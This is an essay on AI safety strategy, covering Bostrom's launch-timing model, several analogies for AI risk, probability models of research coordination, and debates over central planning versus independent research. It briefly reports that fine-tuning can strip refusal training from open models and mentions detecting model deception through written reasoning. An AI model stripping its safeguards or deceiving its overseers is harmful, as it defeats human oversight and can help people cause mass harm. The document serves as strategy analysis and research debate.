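
Most critics object that the paper leaves out the future. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that many people alive today, himself included, care about future generations, so a calculation that ignores those generations misrepresents living people too. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also complains that the paper does not mention consent, and thinks a solid majority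 of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

The omission changes the numbers a lot. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching against other dangers to civilisation as a whole. On that view, the only reason to hurry is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first, and ordinary deaths don't count. If, for illustration, that chance is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. From a starting risk of 50%, the wait is about 38 years instead of 9.4. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

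In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. That is a fair defence of a philosophical exercise, but readers can easily miss the qualification. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, headed the summary of the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Häggström therefore has reason to worry that policymakers will take the paper literally.

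A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that death is the worst outcome in the model. If powerful people align AI to themselves, everyone else could end up in permanent servitude. Some failures would then be worse than death, so the risks the model accepts would be too high.

The model also exaggerates how fast people die. It turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a flat 2.5% chance of death each year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The formula depends on the death rate around the time of launch, and using 0.8% instead of 2.5% lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20. The right answer lies between the two, because people alive today will die at higher rates as they get older. So a person who accepts Bostrom's values can still favour a considerably longer delay than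 his table gives.

### Is there a shore?

Casper doubts that there is a moment after which humanity is safe. He compares AI to nuclear technology, where engineers have practically solved "nuclear alignment", since reactors reliably make electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. The danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions, and he sees no end to it in the foreseeable future. If AI becomes transformative and humanity survives, he expects that one coalition will control it or, more likely, that it will spread. If it spreads, some of the many people who have it will be reckless or malicious. Alignment would be enough for safety only if the people in control were reliably responsible and interactions among many systems caused no disaster. He would put government capacity, transparency and disaster preparation ahead of further alignment work.

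Byrnes replies that this undersells alignment. Without it, he says, more and more people would learn a profitable way to build powerful systems that don't care whether humans live. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses under inadequate precautions, he argues, but it was still worth inventing better ones. Casper answers that AI developers are probably good enough at alignment already, whereas Byrnes expects future systems to be much harder to align than current ones. This is their main disagreement, and if Casper is right, a global plan for alignment research would address the wrong problem.

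Another commenter thinks the struggle will last a few decades at most, since greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems, and people won't face today's institutional difficulties once they have systems far more capable than humans. This points to a weakness in the nuclear comparison, because a bomb cannot help anyone negotiate a treaty. But the hope depends on the systems being aligned and on their owners wanting to use them for everyone's benefit, and Casper doubts that the owners will want this.

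Nielsen doubts that there is a shore to reach because the knowledge that makes an AI useful can also make it dangerous. An AI that understands biology well enough to cure diseases also understands how to cause them. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo that training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Militaries are also unlikely to accept a system that withholds dangerous knowledge. One developer's success at alignment therefore doesn't prevent somebody else from making an unrestricted version, and may even make doing so cheaper.

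He illustrates the side effects with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method safety researchers developed in the 2010s that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, and that success helped to start the present race. Nielsen uses a swimming analogy of his own, in which a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics decides to strengthen their weak arms. This helps up to a point, but a swimmer who trains only their arms gets worse. He thinks people have made the same mistake with alignment by treating one part of safety as the whole. He would rather they built up governance and defences outside the AI companies.

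Nielsen also gives the best objection to his own view. If people in 5000 BCE had imagined individuals with a thousand times their destructive power, they would have predicted ruin, but societies developed laws and democracy instead. He answers that institutions may not adapt quickly enough this time. Whether they do depends partly on how fast the transition happens, so his case for governance is also a case for delay.

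Separating alignment from safety helps with planning. Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment gives the research an endpoint, though he admits that reaching it would be only one step toward a good future. The institutional work that Casper and Nielsen describe has no endpoint, so a plan that ended when alignment was solved would end too early.

### Rival images

Other writers use different analogies. Grace, in TIME in 2023, described a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but each person is tempted to run in case somebody else does. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, compared AI development to a race through a minefield, where everyone wants to be ahead and one careless step can kill them all. Carlsmith imagines an expedition into a cave with patches of slime that give off poison gas if anyone touches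 them. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, picture a rock climber who is certain to fall.

| Image | Can people stop? | What causes the disaster? | Is there an end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Only for a while | A storm, or exhaustion | Yes, the shore |
| Patient | Yes, but the disease kills | The operation or the disease | Yes, recovery |
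| Crowd on ice | Yes | Anyone who runs | Yes, the far side |
| Minefield | Yes, but others may go ahead | Anyone's careless step | Yes, the far side |
| Cave | Yes | Slime that someone missed or didn't clear | Wherever the explorers choose |
| Climber | No | Her own fall | No |

The original analogy wrongly treats humanity as one swimmer, and the ice and minefield analogies correct this. On the ice, the main danger is other people's behaviour, so persuading them to slow down is as useful as walking well oneself.

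The cave is the most useful of these for organising research, because its parts stand for different kinds of work. A heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly stands for safety progress, a weak flashlight for risk evaluation, and the explorers' ability to wait until the path is clear for restraint in developing more capable AI. Explorers with an excellent lamp still die if they can't see the slime, and a field that puts all its effort into making systems safer and none into finding out whether they are safe can fail in the same way. But the cave makes stopping look easy, and Carlsmith acknowledges that developers who fear their rivals may continue anyway.

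Cappelen and colleagues use the analogy of a climber to challenge AI safety work as a whole. The climber asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They argue that safety measures similarly allow AI to become more powerful before its first serious failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If such a failure is certain, and is worse the more powerful AI is when it happens, people should not provide the safety measures. They present this argument as a puzzle and ask defenders of AI safety which premise they reject.

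The obvious premise to reject is that failure is certain. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance of ever having one is only about 19%. But if the yearly chance never falls below 1%, the chance of having one is at least 63% over a century and 95% over three. Cappelen and colleagues expect such a floor, because safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and because reliability gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. Their argument therefore depends on humanity never reaching a stable state in which the yearly risk keeps shrinking. If humanity can reach one, safety measures, like the climber's chalk, may help it get there.

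Even for someone who doubts that there is a ledge, the argument applies better to some safety work than to others. It applies best to techniques that make AI more usable and so speed its growth, which is also Nielsen's complaint. Measures that limit the damage a failing system can do are more like nets under the climber, which soften a fall without helping her up. Cappelen and colleagues think this reply also faces serious difficulties, but a planner who took the climber analogy seriously would still have reason to favour such measures.

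## Why would a coordinated plan help?

BlueDot, an organisation best known for its AI safety courses, complains in *A playbook for field strategy* that nobody in AI safety has the job of checking which safeguards are missing. Most people in the field look after their own organisation or role, so nobody is responsible for the strategy of the field as a whole.

Someone who had recently come to AI safety from business strategy noticed the same thing after asking about 30 people in the field what the overall plan was. There was no agreed answer, and many of them were doing impressive work without thinking about how it fitted into a wider strategy. These conversations were not a survey, but other observers have the same impression. *Introducing SyDFAIS*, a proposal for organising the field, lists 247 actors as of December 2024 and names the lack of a shared agenda as one of their main problems.

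People who want a plan give several reasons for it, and some of these are much stronger than others.

### Necessary parts that nobody works on

The simplest argument for a coordinated plan is that making AI safe requires several different things, and people who choose their work separately will probably leave at least one of them undone. If so, the field could do excellent work on everything else and still fail, unless somebody compares what is needed with what people are doing.

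The newcomer, who went on to make the case for a central plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking whether a project's complete success would make AI safe. If Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, found a method that could contain even a misaligned superintelligence, somebody would still have to get every developer to use it. It would also be hard to get developers to adopt a safer way of training AI, because switching might cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars or take several years. An agreement between the United States and China would need enforcement, and it wouldn't bind other states or small groups.

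In all three cases the missing part is getting everyone to adopt a solution. Karnofsky called this "the deployment problem" in 2022, and the newcomer thinks the field has neglected it since. That may be right, but the only figure given is that less than 5% of the field works on it, and the newcomer admits to picking that number arbitrarily.

Some researchers also see gaps within technical work. Soares reviewed a range of research proposals to explain why he thinks one hard part of alignment is neglected. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point suddenly carry over to many new areas, but its good behaviour will not.

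In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. He was more worried that hardly any of the 300 had a plausible way to solve the central problem within five years. He expected reinforcement learning from human feedback to fail on superhuman systems, because people won't be able to judge their answers reliably. He thought much of the field was doing theory far removed from real models, or improving methods that would predictably fail on stronger ones. AI companies mostly meant to improvise, using each generation of AI to help align the next. Aschenbrenner thought this might work but should have been the fallback. His call for an effort on the scale of the moon landing supports adding people at least as much as it supports having a plan.

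People can disagree about whether a part is missing. *PSA*, a more recent forum post, names only a few groups that work directly on aligning superintelligence, including the Alignment Research Center and parts of Google DeepMind. According to the post, most of the field does other things, such as testing what models can do or working on policy. One commenter counted a few hundred people by including those who study how to supervise and understand current models, since the commenter expects that research to remain useful for stronger ones. A directory of researchers would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether methods for today's models will carry over to superintelligence. A planner would have to take a view on that before listing the gaps.

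### An example with ten problems and twenty teams

A small calculation shows how easily gaps appear. Suppose that safety requires solutions to ten problems, everyone knows what the ten are, and each of 20 teams picks one at random. The chance that all 20 teams miss a particular problem is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so on average 1.2 of the ten problems get nobody. The chance that every problem gets at least one team is

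P = Σ (−1)ᵏ C(10, k) (1 − k/10)²⁰ ≈ 0.21, with k running from 0 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* problems out of ten. So 20 teams cover everything only 21% of the time, although there are twice as many teams as problems. A planner who assigns the teams can cover all ten problems with ten teams and have ten left over. If the teams keep choosing at random, it takes 51 of them to reach a 95% chance of full coverage.

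But real teams don't choose blindly. Suppose they choose one after another, and each has some chance of first checking what the others are working on. A team that checks takes a problem no one else is working on, if there is one, and a team that doesn't picks at random.

| Chance that a team looks first | Chance that all ten problems get a team |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 25% | 82% |
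| 50% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% |

Teams that can see each other's choices therefore close most of the gap on their own, even if only a quarter of them look. In this example, the field needs a good public record of who is doing what, with little need for anyone to give orders.

The map has to be accurate, though. *Path to Victory*, a forum post about gaps in the field, warns that people can also lose because they wrongly think somebody has a gap covered. Suppose twenty teams each check for gaps before choosing a problem. The first ten take one problem each, but one of them isn't up to the job and doesn't admit it. The other ten see no gap, so they choose at random, and there is a 35% chance that none of them picks the problem that needs help.

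Teams also have to be willing to fill the gaps they see. If a problem is so dull or so hard to publish on that each team has only a 2% chance of choosing it, there is a 67% chance that none of 20 teams will work on it. Because teams can know about such a gap and still avoid it, a funder who pays someone to work on it would do more good than a better map of the gaps.

A problem may still go unsolved when a team is working on it. If each team has an independent 80% chance of solving its problem, a planner who assigns two teams to each of the ten problems gets all ten solved 66% of the time. If the teams choose problems at random, all ten are solved only 8% of the time.

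These results depend on the starting assumptions that safety needs all ten parts and that people know those parts in advance. If any one successful approach would be enough, the advantage of assigning teams mostly disappears. If there is an eleventh necessary problem that the planner has never heard of, assigned teams never cover everything, while twenty independent teams that between them knew of all eleven and picked at random would cover them all 11% of the time.

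### Duplicated work and results that do not fit together

Another argument is that a plan would free some researchers from duplicating work. There are few skilled researchers and perhaps little time, and people who can't see one another's work will sometimes repeat it. *The Missing Piece*, an essay that calls for a "grand strategy" for AI, and *Introducing SyDFAIS* both list duplicated work among the problems caused by poor coordination, but neither measures how much duplication there is.

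Some duplication is useful. In the example above, putting a second team on each problem raises the chance of solving all ten from 11% to 66%. Scientists also repeat one another's experiments to check whether the results hold. Duplication is wasteful when neither team knows about the other and nobody compares the results. A shared list of projects would prevent much of that waste without a coordinated plan.

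A more serious problem is that results may not build on one another. Many results are useful only in combination, and teams that choose their assumptions separately may choose incompatible ones. The field could then produce much sound work that achieves little together. The newcomer compares this to a craftsperson who spends months carving a door for a new community centre, then finds that the building is an open pavilion with no walls.

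Something similar could happen in alignment research. Suppose one team learns to catch deception by reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Another team develops a safer training method that happens to produce models that reason without writing anything down. Both teams have succeeded, but nobody can use the two results together. If one team then has to start again, that adds to the project's serial work.

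*The Missing Piece* says the same thing happens between professions, where technical researchers develop solutions that nobody can implement and policy specialists write rules without technical grounding. The essay cites smallpox eradication and the development of Linux, the free operating system, as cases where scattered groups worked coherently. Linux is an odd example to use in favour of a central plan, because its contributors largely choose their own tasks. But maintainers decide which changes go in, so the pieces have to fit. Alignment researchers could copy that by agreeing on common tests and on the kinds of model their methods must work with.

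BlueDot tried to make different groups' work fit together by dividing the path to AI safety into milestones that different groups could take responsibility for. The first is the technical ability to control advanced AI, and the next is an arrangement under which developers deploy only AI they can control. Later milestones are stopping the owners of AI from dominating everyone else and preserving most people's power and livelihoods as work is automated. BlueDot found that this gave clearer direction than a long list of risks, but that the problems might not arise in this order, since a struggle over power could break out while developers were still trying to coordinate.

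### Writing a plan as a test

A plan may be useful even if nobody follows it. People can avoid the hardest part of a problem as long as they describe their approach vaguely. Writing down who will do what, and why it should work, makes the omission visible. An organisation that cannot write such a plan has probably not faced the hardest part.

Yudkowsky made a sweeping version of this argument in 2022, in his list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He wrote that humanity has no plan, and that worlds that survive have had one for decades, written down and not secret. In those worlds, the people in charge look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to others. When someone raises a danger that might appear later, experts either work out what to do or explain why it won't happen. Half the people who would have gone into string theory have gone into alignment instead and made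 progress. He added that many of these worlds die anyway, because they have to get something very hard right on the first attempt.

We have no other worlds to compare with ours, so this describes what Yudkowsky thinks competence would look like. It is most persuasive if he is right that alignment must succeed on the first attempt. Engineers usually find the flaws in a plan when something breaks, but if they can't risk a failure, they have to find those flaws by analyzing the plan beforehand.

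Later that year Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to the AI companies. OpenAI had published its approach to alignment research, which relied on somewhat unaligned AI to help align stronger AI. The two disagreed with the approach but strongly approved of OpenAI for having a plan and publishing it. Their colleague Rob Bensinger then wrote up a challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. The companies could leave out sensitive details, and their plans could branch where they expected to learn something important. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one.

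According to the challenge, a plan is useful because it puts a project's crucial assumptions in one place, even though nobody should expect events to follow it. People can then see whether the assumptions contradict each other, and when one turns out to be false, they can find everything that depended on it. If several companies publish plans, they may also compete to have the most sensible one.

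Some readers objected that MIRI should have sent the companies a draft to check its impression. One commenter would have been very surprised to learn that the companies had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no consensus or no clear document. The lack of a document is therefore weaker evidence that a company hasn't thought about strategy. Publishing a plan doesn't show much either, since Yudkowsky expects some organisations to write a pretend one to look good. Companies have published much more since then, so the useful question now is whether their documents pass the test.

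BlueDot's *What makes a good AI safety plan* requires a plan to specify "who does what, when, how and why" and to leave the world in a good state if everyone carries it out. The plan's actions must also be feasible, which generally rules out plans that need powerful actors to work against their own interests. A document that promises to solve alignment without saying how does not meet these requirements. The requirements are much harder to meet together than separately, because powerful actors often have reasons to refuse the measures that would be sufficient.

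### Agreeing triggers before a crisis

In AI safety, a "warning shot" is an accident serious enough to frighten people but short of a catastrophe. Governments and companies might be willing to act after one, though perhaps not for long. Working out a good response takes time, and anyone who stands to lose from it will argue that the facts don't call for one. So it makes sense to agree beforehand which events will lead to which actions. The closest published argument to this is from BlueDot, which asks how people could prepare so that a warning shot leads to well-informed action instead of "chaotic knee-jerk responses".

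Suppose several companies would need two months to agree on what to do after an accident and one month to do it. Agreeing beforehand would cut the delay from three months to one. Hiring more negotiators during the crisis would not help much, because the steps of such a negotiation mostly have to happen one after another.

Nuclear history gives this argument some support. *The Missing Piece* claims that nuclear risks stabilised only after states replaced informal restraint with test-ban treaties and ways of verifying compliance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which suggests that a scare can produce an agreement. But negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so proposals already existed when the governments became willing to sign.

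The hard part is choosing triggers that people will recognise. *The Missing Piece* describes a grand strategy as a plan for what each of several actors should do in every scenario they may meet. Nobody could write all of that down. A branching plan that covers a few likely scenarios is more realistic, but it still needs measurements that the parties accept, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows. Rivals would have even more reason to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour, so a trigger works better if it specifies a test and an outsider to judge the result.

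### Who would write it?

In the newcomer's first draft of a plan, people must solve four problems (misalignment, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents) and then find a way to enforce the solutions worldwide. Each item would expand into more detailed versions so that researchers could see where their work fits. One plan would stay at the top of a public forum until people agreed on a better one. Critics would ideally propose an alternative when they objected, but anyone who saw a flaw and had no remedy could add the flaw to a list of things to fix.

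The draft is deliberately crude, and its author admits that it skips over many difficulties, but its flaws show how the method is supposed to work. The more detailed version relies on spotting dangerous training runs by the computing power or energy they use. But the newcomer cites a figure from the research institute Epoch AI that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a run would need 1/243 as much after five years, and developers could also spread it over many sites. The newcomer has no answer to this, and hopes that an unsolved problem in the middle of the field's main plan would attract people to work on it.

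The proposal also needs a definition of success. The newcomer suggests reducing the risk of extinction from AI to one in 14 million per century, a number taken from the chance of a fatal crash on a single flight. Nobody could measure a risk that small, so nobody would know when the plan was complete.

Commenters mostly liked the idea. One, who had helped to build a public map of AI safety organisations, looked at AI-Plans, a website where people post plans and vote on them, and found only one plan with a score above zero. The commenter took this as evidence that people in the field criticise readily but rarely offer alternatives, though it might also mean that few people used the site. The commenter also suggested collecting every organisation's explanation of how its work should lead to safety, which would be an easy first step towards the map in the example above. Others replied that serious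 partial plans already existed, including a technical one from Google.

The newcomer answers most objections by fitting them into the plan. If a single plan might be wrong, it can reserve resources for alternatives. If it's too early to choose, people can agree to explore widely for two years and then look again. These suggestions are sensible, but they make the thesis hard to disagree with, because almost any agreed way of dividing up the work now counts as a plan.

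BlueDot's strategy for 2025 included a team to "build the plan for AI safety", and one staff member spent more than 100 hours on the problem in a single month. They started with about five major risks and arrived at roughly 25 scenarios, 125 steps at which something could go wrong and potentially thousands of preventive measures. The measures often conflicted, and the results tended to be generally good things to do, with no indication of which mattered most. The teams in the example list the necessary parts in advance, but few people could have done so for AI safety.

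BlueDot's later playbook instead recommends reading widely, talking to about 50 experts in 50 days, and working out why the field isn't already succeeding before proposing what to do. BlueDot has used this method to draft strategies for narrower problems in biosecurity, such as disinfecting air with ultraviolet light and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These drafts suggest that one small organisation can write a strategy for a well-defined problem. But AI safety is much less well defined, and BlueDot warns in the playbook that combining experts' opinions may produce only "a vague mush".

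### What can dath ilan show?

Yudkowsky has imagined dath ilan, a version of Earth whose people are far better than we are at reasoning and acting together. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* collects the relevant passages from his stories and posts. A few generations before the stories take place, the head of the Keepers, whose job is to think about dangerous ideas, calls a secret meeting of the legislature. She tells its members that the universe is more dangerous than people had hoped and that civilisation must shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

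The government slows or halts several technologies and introduces surveillance more pervasive than anyone had considered. About a fifth of the world's smart people pretend to burn out or retire, then work in secret on the new project. The public never discusses advanced AI, but schools teach many of the ideas needed to understand the danger. The basic theory behind the project gets wide publicity under other names, apparently so that many people will check it for errors.

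In one story, a character reports a 97% chance that dath ilan will eventually revive its frozen dead. Yudkowsky has confirmed that this means he thinks dath ilan would solve alignment in 97% of worlds. He expects our world to fail for lack of time, talent and coordination, and dath ilan illustrates how much of each he thinks the problem needs. A fifth of Aschenbrenner's 100,000 machine-learning researchers would be 20,000 people, about 67 times as many as he counted in alignment.

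The dath ilan story isn't evidence that coordination would work, because Yudkowsky decides what happens in it. The 97% is his opinion about a world he designed. He gave it wise leaders, citizens who trust them, and reliable methods of prediction, which real planners lack. Dath ilan also started generations early. One reader doubts that even such a society would have singled out AI in time, since it would have had to slow every technology that looked equally risky at that stage.

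Real institutions could not safely copy dath ilan's arrangement either. A character concedes that if the Keepers were corrupt, they could be steering the whole civilisation without anyone noticing. The secrecy is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's description of surviving worlds, whose plans are not secret. If a plan is public, outsiders can find its mistakes, but people who want to evade it can also learn what to expect. The newcomer proposes publishing the plan's structure and its unfilled jobs while withholding details such as how hardware monitoring works.

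## When would central planning make the research worse?

A planner who assigns teams to problems has to know what the problems are and roughly which approaches are promising. Opponents of a global plan think nobody knows this about alignment. If they are right, a plan could pull researchers away from the approach that would have worked, and it would do more damage the more faithfully people followed it.

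### When any one approach would be enough

In the earlier example with twenty teams, safety needed solutions to all ten problems, and a planner did far better than teams that chose at random. The result reverses if the ten are rival approaches to a single problem and any one of them would solve it. Suppose each approach has a 10% chance of working when a tenth of the field pursues it, and they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is

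1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Now suppose a planner assigns the whole field to one favoured approach, and the extra people raise that approach's chance of working from 10% to 30%. The field's overall chance of success still falls, from 65% to 30%.

The example favours the planner more if research has a minimum size, because a tenth of the field may be too small to finish anything properly. If each small effort has only a 2% chance, spreading people out succeeds 18% of the time, and putting everyone on the favourite is the better strategy. The two strategies are equal when each small effort has a chance of about 3.5%. This could matter in alignment because some experiments need as much computing power as a large training run, and ten groups with a tenth each might not be able to do any of them.

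Having more time also changes the comparison, because if the favourite fails, the field can move to its second choice, and then to its third. If each concentrated attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of three succeeds 66% of the time, about as often as spreading out. But three attempts take three times as long as one, so a planner with a short deadline gets only one. People also have to recognise each failure and survive it.

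The assumption in the example that most needs checking is independence. Suppose all ten approaches rely on the same belief, for instance that the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning it actually uses. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but none can work if the belief is false. If *q* is the chance that it is true, each approach has a chance of 0.1/q when it is, and the chance that at least one works is

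P = q × (1 − (1 − 0.1/q)¹⁰).

| Chance that the shared belief is true | Correlation between any two approaches | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 65% |
| 75% | 0.04 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.11 | 45% |
| 30% | 0.26 | 29% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 20% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |

A correlation of about 0.26 is enough to cancel the whole advantage of spreading effort across research programmes. That is weak by most standards, so ten programmes could look varied and still be little better than betting on one.

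Researchers who choose freely can easily end up in this position, since they read the same papers, experiment on the same models and talk to each other. A planner who noticed the shared belief could move five of the ten teams to approaches that rely on a different one. If each belief has a 30% chance of being true, independently of the other, moving them would raise the chance of success from 29% to 45%. The planner wouldn't need to know which belief is true or which approach is best.

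A plan can prescribe a portfolio, a spread of approaches chosen so that they don't all fail for the same reason. The objection from uncertainty applies to plans that bet on a single approach, and a portfolio answers most of it in theory. In practice a portfolio is hard to maintain, because its managers have to keep funding work they expect to fail, despite repeated pressure to move the money to the favoured approach.

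### Knowledge that never reaches the planner

Even a planner who wants variety has to find out what people know. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this was the main difficulty in running an economy from the centre. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he wrote that a planner could perhaps assemble the best experts, but much useful knowledge is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" rather than scientific knowledge, and people can use it only if they decide for themselves.

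An engineer at an AI company might know that a promising method needs weeks of fiddling with its settings before it works, or might have a hunch that an odd result from last month's training run is worth following up. The hunch would be hard to justify on a form, and by the time a committee had considered it, the company might have stopped using the model from that run.

People in a market learn something from prices about what others know and want. Science needs a different mechanism, and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described one in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He asked readers to imagine several helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among them doesn't work, because few of one person's pieces fit each other, and giving everyone a complete set isn't much better. The helpers do best if they all work on one puzzle in sight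 of each other, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. If one person directed them all, the group could do only as well as that person could alone. For the same reason, Polanyi expected central direction to bring science almost to a standstill.

Polanyi contrasted the puzzle with shelling peas, where people get just as much done if they work in separate rooms. Some alignment research is like shelling peas, such as running the same safety test on twelve models, and a manager can assign that work without losing anything. His argument applies to the rest, where each result changes what is worth trying next.

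But coordination is harder in alignment than the puzzle suggests. Anyone can see whether two pieces fit, while alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result has solved anything. Scientists in Polanyi's account also adjust to each other by reading published results, but AI companies keep their best models and many of their findings private. METR had to spend weeks inside Anthropic for its research there. If companies won't publish, this adjustment can't work properly, and getting the results out might take an agreement between them, which would be a kind of plan even though it wouldn't tell anyone what to work on.

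Polanyi was arguing against a movement to plan research. In January 1943, encouraged by reports of successful planning in the Soviet Union, Britain's Association of Scientific Workers filled a large hall in London and decided that research should no longer be an end in itself. Polanyi sympathised with the motive but thought the aim impossible, because nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for. Two years later he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme and could not name a technical use for the theory of relativity. Within months there was an atomic bomb, which released energy in accordance with Einstein's equation.

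The story is a good warning against choosing basic research for its expected uses. It is also awkward for Polanyi, since one of the most centrally directed research projects in history was building the atomic bomb while he spoke. His agreement with Hayek is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were associates and both belonged to the Mont Pelerin Society, which promoted free markets.

### Shared errors and power over careers

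If everyone follows one plan, they all repeat any mistake in it. In an unplanned field, somebody is usually working on the unfashionable idea. If the planner also controls grants, people who see the mistake may keep quiet for fear of losing their funding.

Unplanned science has authorities too. Polanyi says that established scientific opinion controls university posts, journals, textbooks and grants, among other things. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh reported experiments in which hydrogen atoms gave a metal wire far more energy than seemed possible. Other physicists couldn't find anything wrong with the experiments but ignored them, and Polanyi thinks they missed nothing by doing so. He admits that the same attitude will sometimes suppress excellent unorthodox work for a time, but he accepts this because it also keeps out cranks. He is reassured that scientists hold this authority over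 one another, with no one above them.

A leading scientist's death can show how much such authority deters others. In 2019 the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues published a study of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, comparing their research areas with similar areas whose leaders had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers also drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Since the scientists didn't choose when to die, this is better evidence than a simple comparison of fields with and without stars. None of these scientists had formal power to direct their field, so a planner with the same prestige and a budget would probably deter more people.

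In AI safety, Open Philanthropy and a handful of other funders already have some of this power because they have paid for much of the research. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. An alignment researcher from outside the movement complained on LessWrong that several of its funders say they want work done before a field has settled on a shared framework, which gives the people they pay a reason never to settle on one. Even if the complaint is unfair, a shared error like this could arise without anyone writing a plan.

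A public plan might help here, because critics could at least see what the funders were assuming. It would help less if the same people wrote the plan, paid for the work and judged the results.

### How much detail does a plan need?

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a plan. In 2022 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, doubted Yudkowsky's claim that surviving worlds have had a written plan for decades, at least in the sense Yudkowsky meant. A commenter on his reply thought the argument was less about holes in plans than about how much detail something needs before it counts as a plan. If the plan is to keep doing alignment research until the problem is solved, whether it has a hole depends on how hard alignment is, which people already disagree about. The commenter also doubted that progress needs a very detailed plan, since the Wright brothers' plan for inventing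 the aeroplane worked but would not have met Yudkowsky's standard.

Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky doesn't think detailed plans are generally necessary, only that people can't solve alignment by trial and error.

The Wrights did rely on trial and error, but they were careful to make many of their mistakes early, when mistakes did less damage. They threw out the published tables of aerodynamic data, built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. They also flew gliders for three seasons before they added an engine in 1903.

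Alignment researchers hope to learn from weaker AI models as the Wrights learned from testing wings in a wind tunnel. But a writer on LessWrong points out that nobody can safely simulate an intelligent system, because an accurate simulation would itself be that system. Testing a wing in a wind tunnel doesn't carry this danger, and the Wrights risked only their own lives. If the important failures show up in weak models, alignment researchers can learn as they go, with only a rough plan. Otherwise, they have to do more of the thinking beforehand.

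Christiano's position is between the two. If alignment is hard, he expects that what people end up doing won't closely follow any existing plan, except perhaps at a very high level. But he also thinks that the best possible worlds have many very good plans and a lot of analysis of how they would play out, and he did not think our world had a plan with an acceptably high chance of working. This seems roughly right, since rejecting Yudkowsky's standard doesn't justify having only very vague plans.

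Extra detail also has drawbacks. One reader of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, wanted to know how it would change if AI's ability to improve itself stalled. Another preferred a one-line rule that no new AI should be trained until there is a very strong consensus that it's a good idea. This reader doubted that regulators could keep making the fine judgements Plan A requires about which systems are safe. The simple rule requires fewer judgements, but somebody would still have to decide when the consensus was strong enough.

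### Three directed projects

Governments have directed large research efforts before, with mixed results.

| | Manhattan Project | Human Genome Project | US war on cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build an atomic bomb before Germany did | Read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA | Conquer cancer |
| Cost | About $2 billion at the time | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | About $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years, and well over $100 billion since |
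| Duration | 1942 to 1945 | 1990 to 2003 | 1971 to the present |
| Understanding at the start | Physicists understood fission, but nobody could make the materials in bulk | Biologists could read DNA, but slowly and expensively | Nobody knew what went wrong in most cancer cells |
| Outcome | Working bombs in three years | About 92% of the genome, two years early | No general cure, but a death rate about a third below its 1991 peak |

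The Manhattan Project is the usual example of successful central planning, but it also pursued several approaches at once. In 1942 its leaders didn't know how best to make the material for a bomb, so they supported three ways of separating uranium and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. They soon dropped the centrifuge, one of the uranium methods, and later added a different one. At the Los Alamos laboratory, most of the work on a plutonium bomb went into a gun design, which fired one piece of plutonium into another. A small group under Seth Neddermeyer studied implosion, which squeezes the plutonium from all sides.

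In 1944 measurements showed that plutonium from the reactors would start reacting too early in a gun-type bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, reorganised the laboratory around implosion, and a year later that design worked. If the project had funded only the favoured gun design, the plutonium programme would have had to start again. Oppenheimer also held regular meetings where scientists could discuss each other's work, although the army would have preferred to keep them apart. This let people inside the laboratory see the whole problem, even though the project had a central plan.

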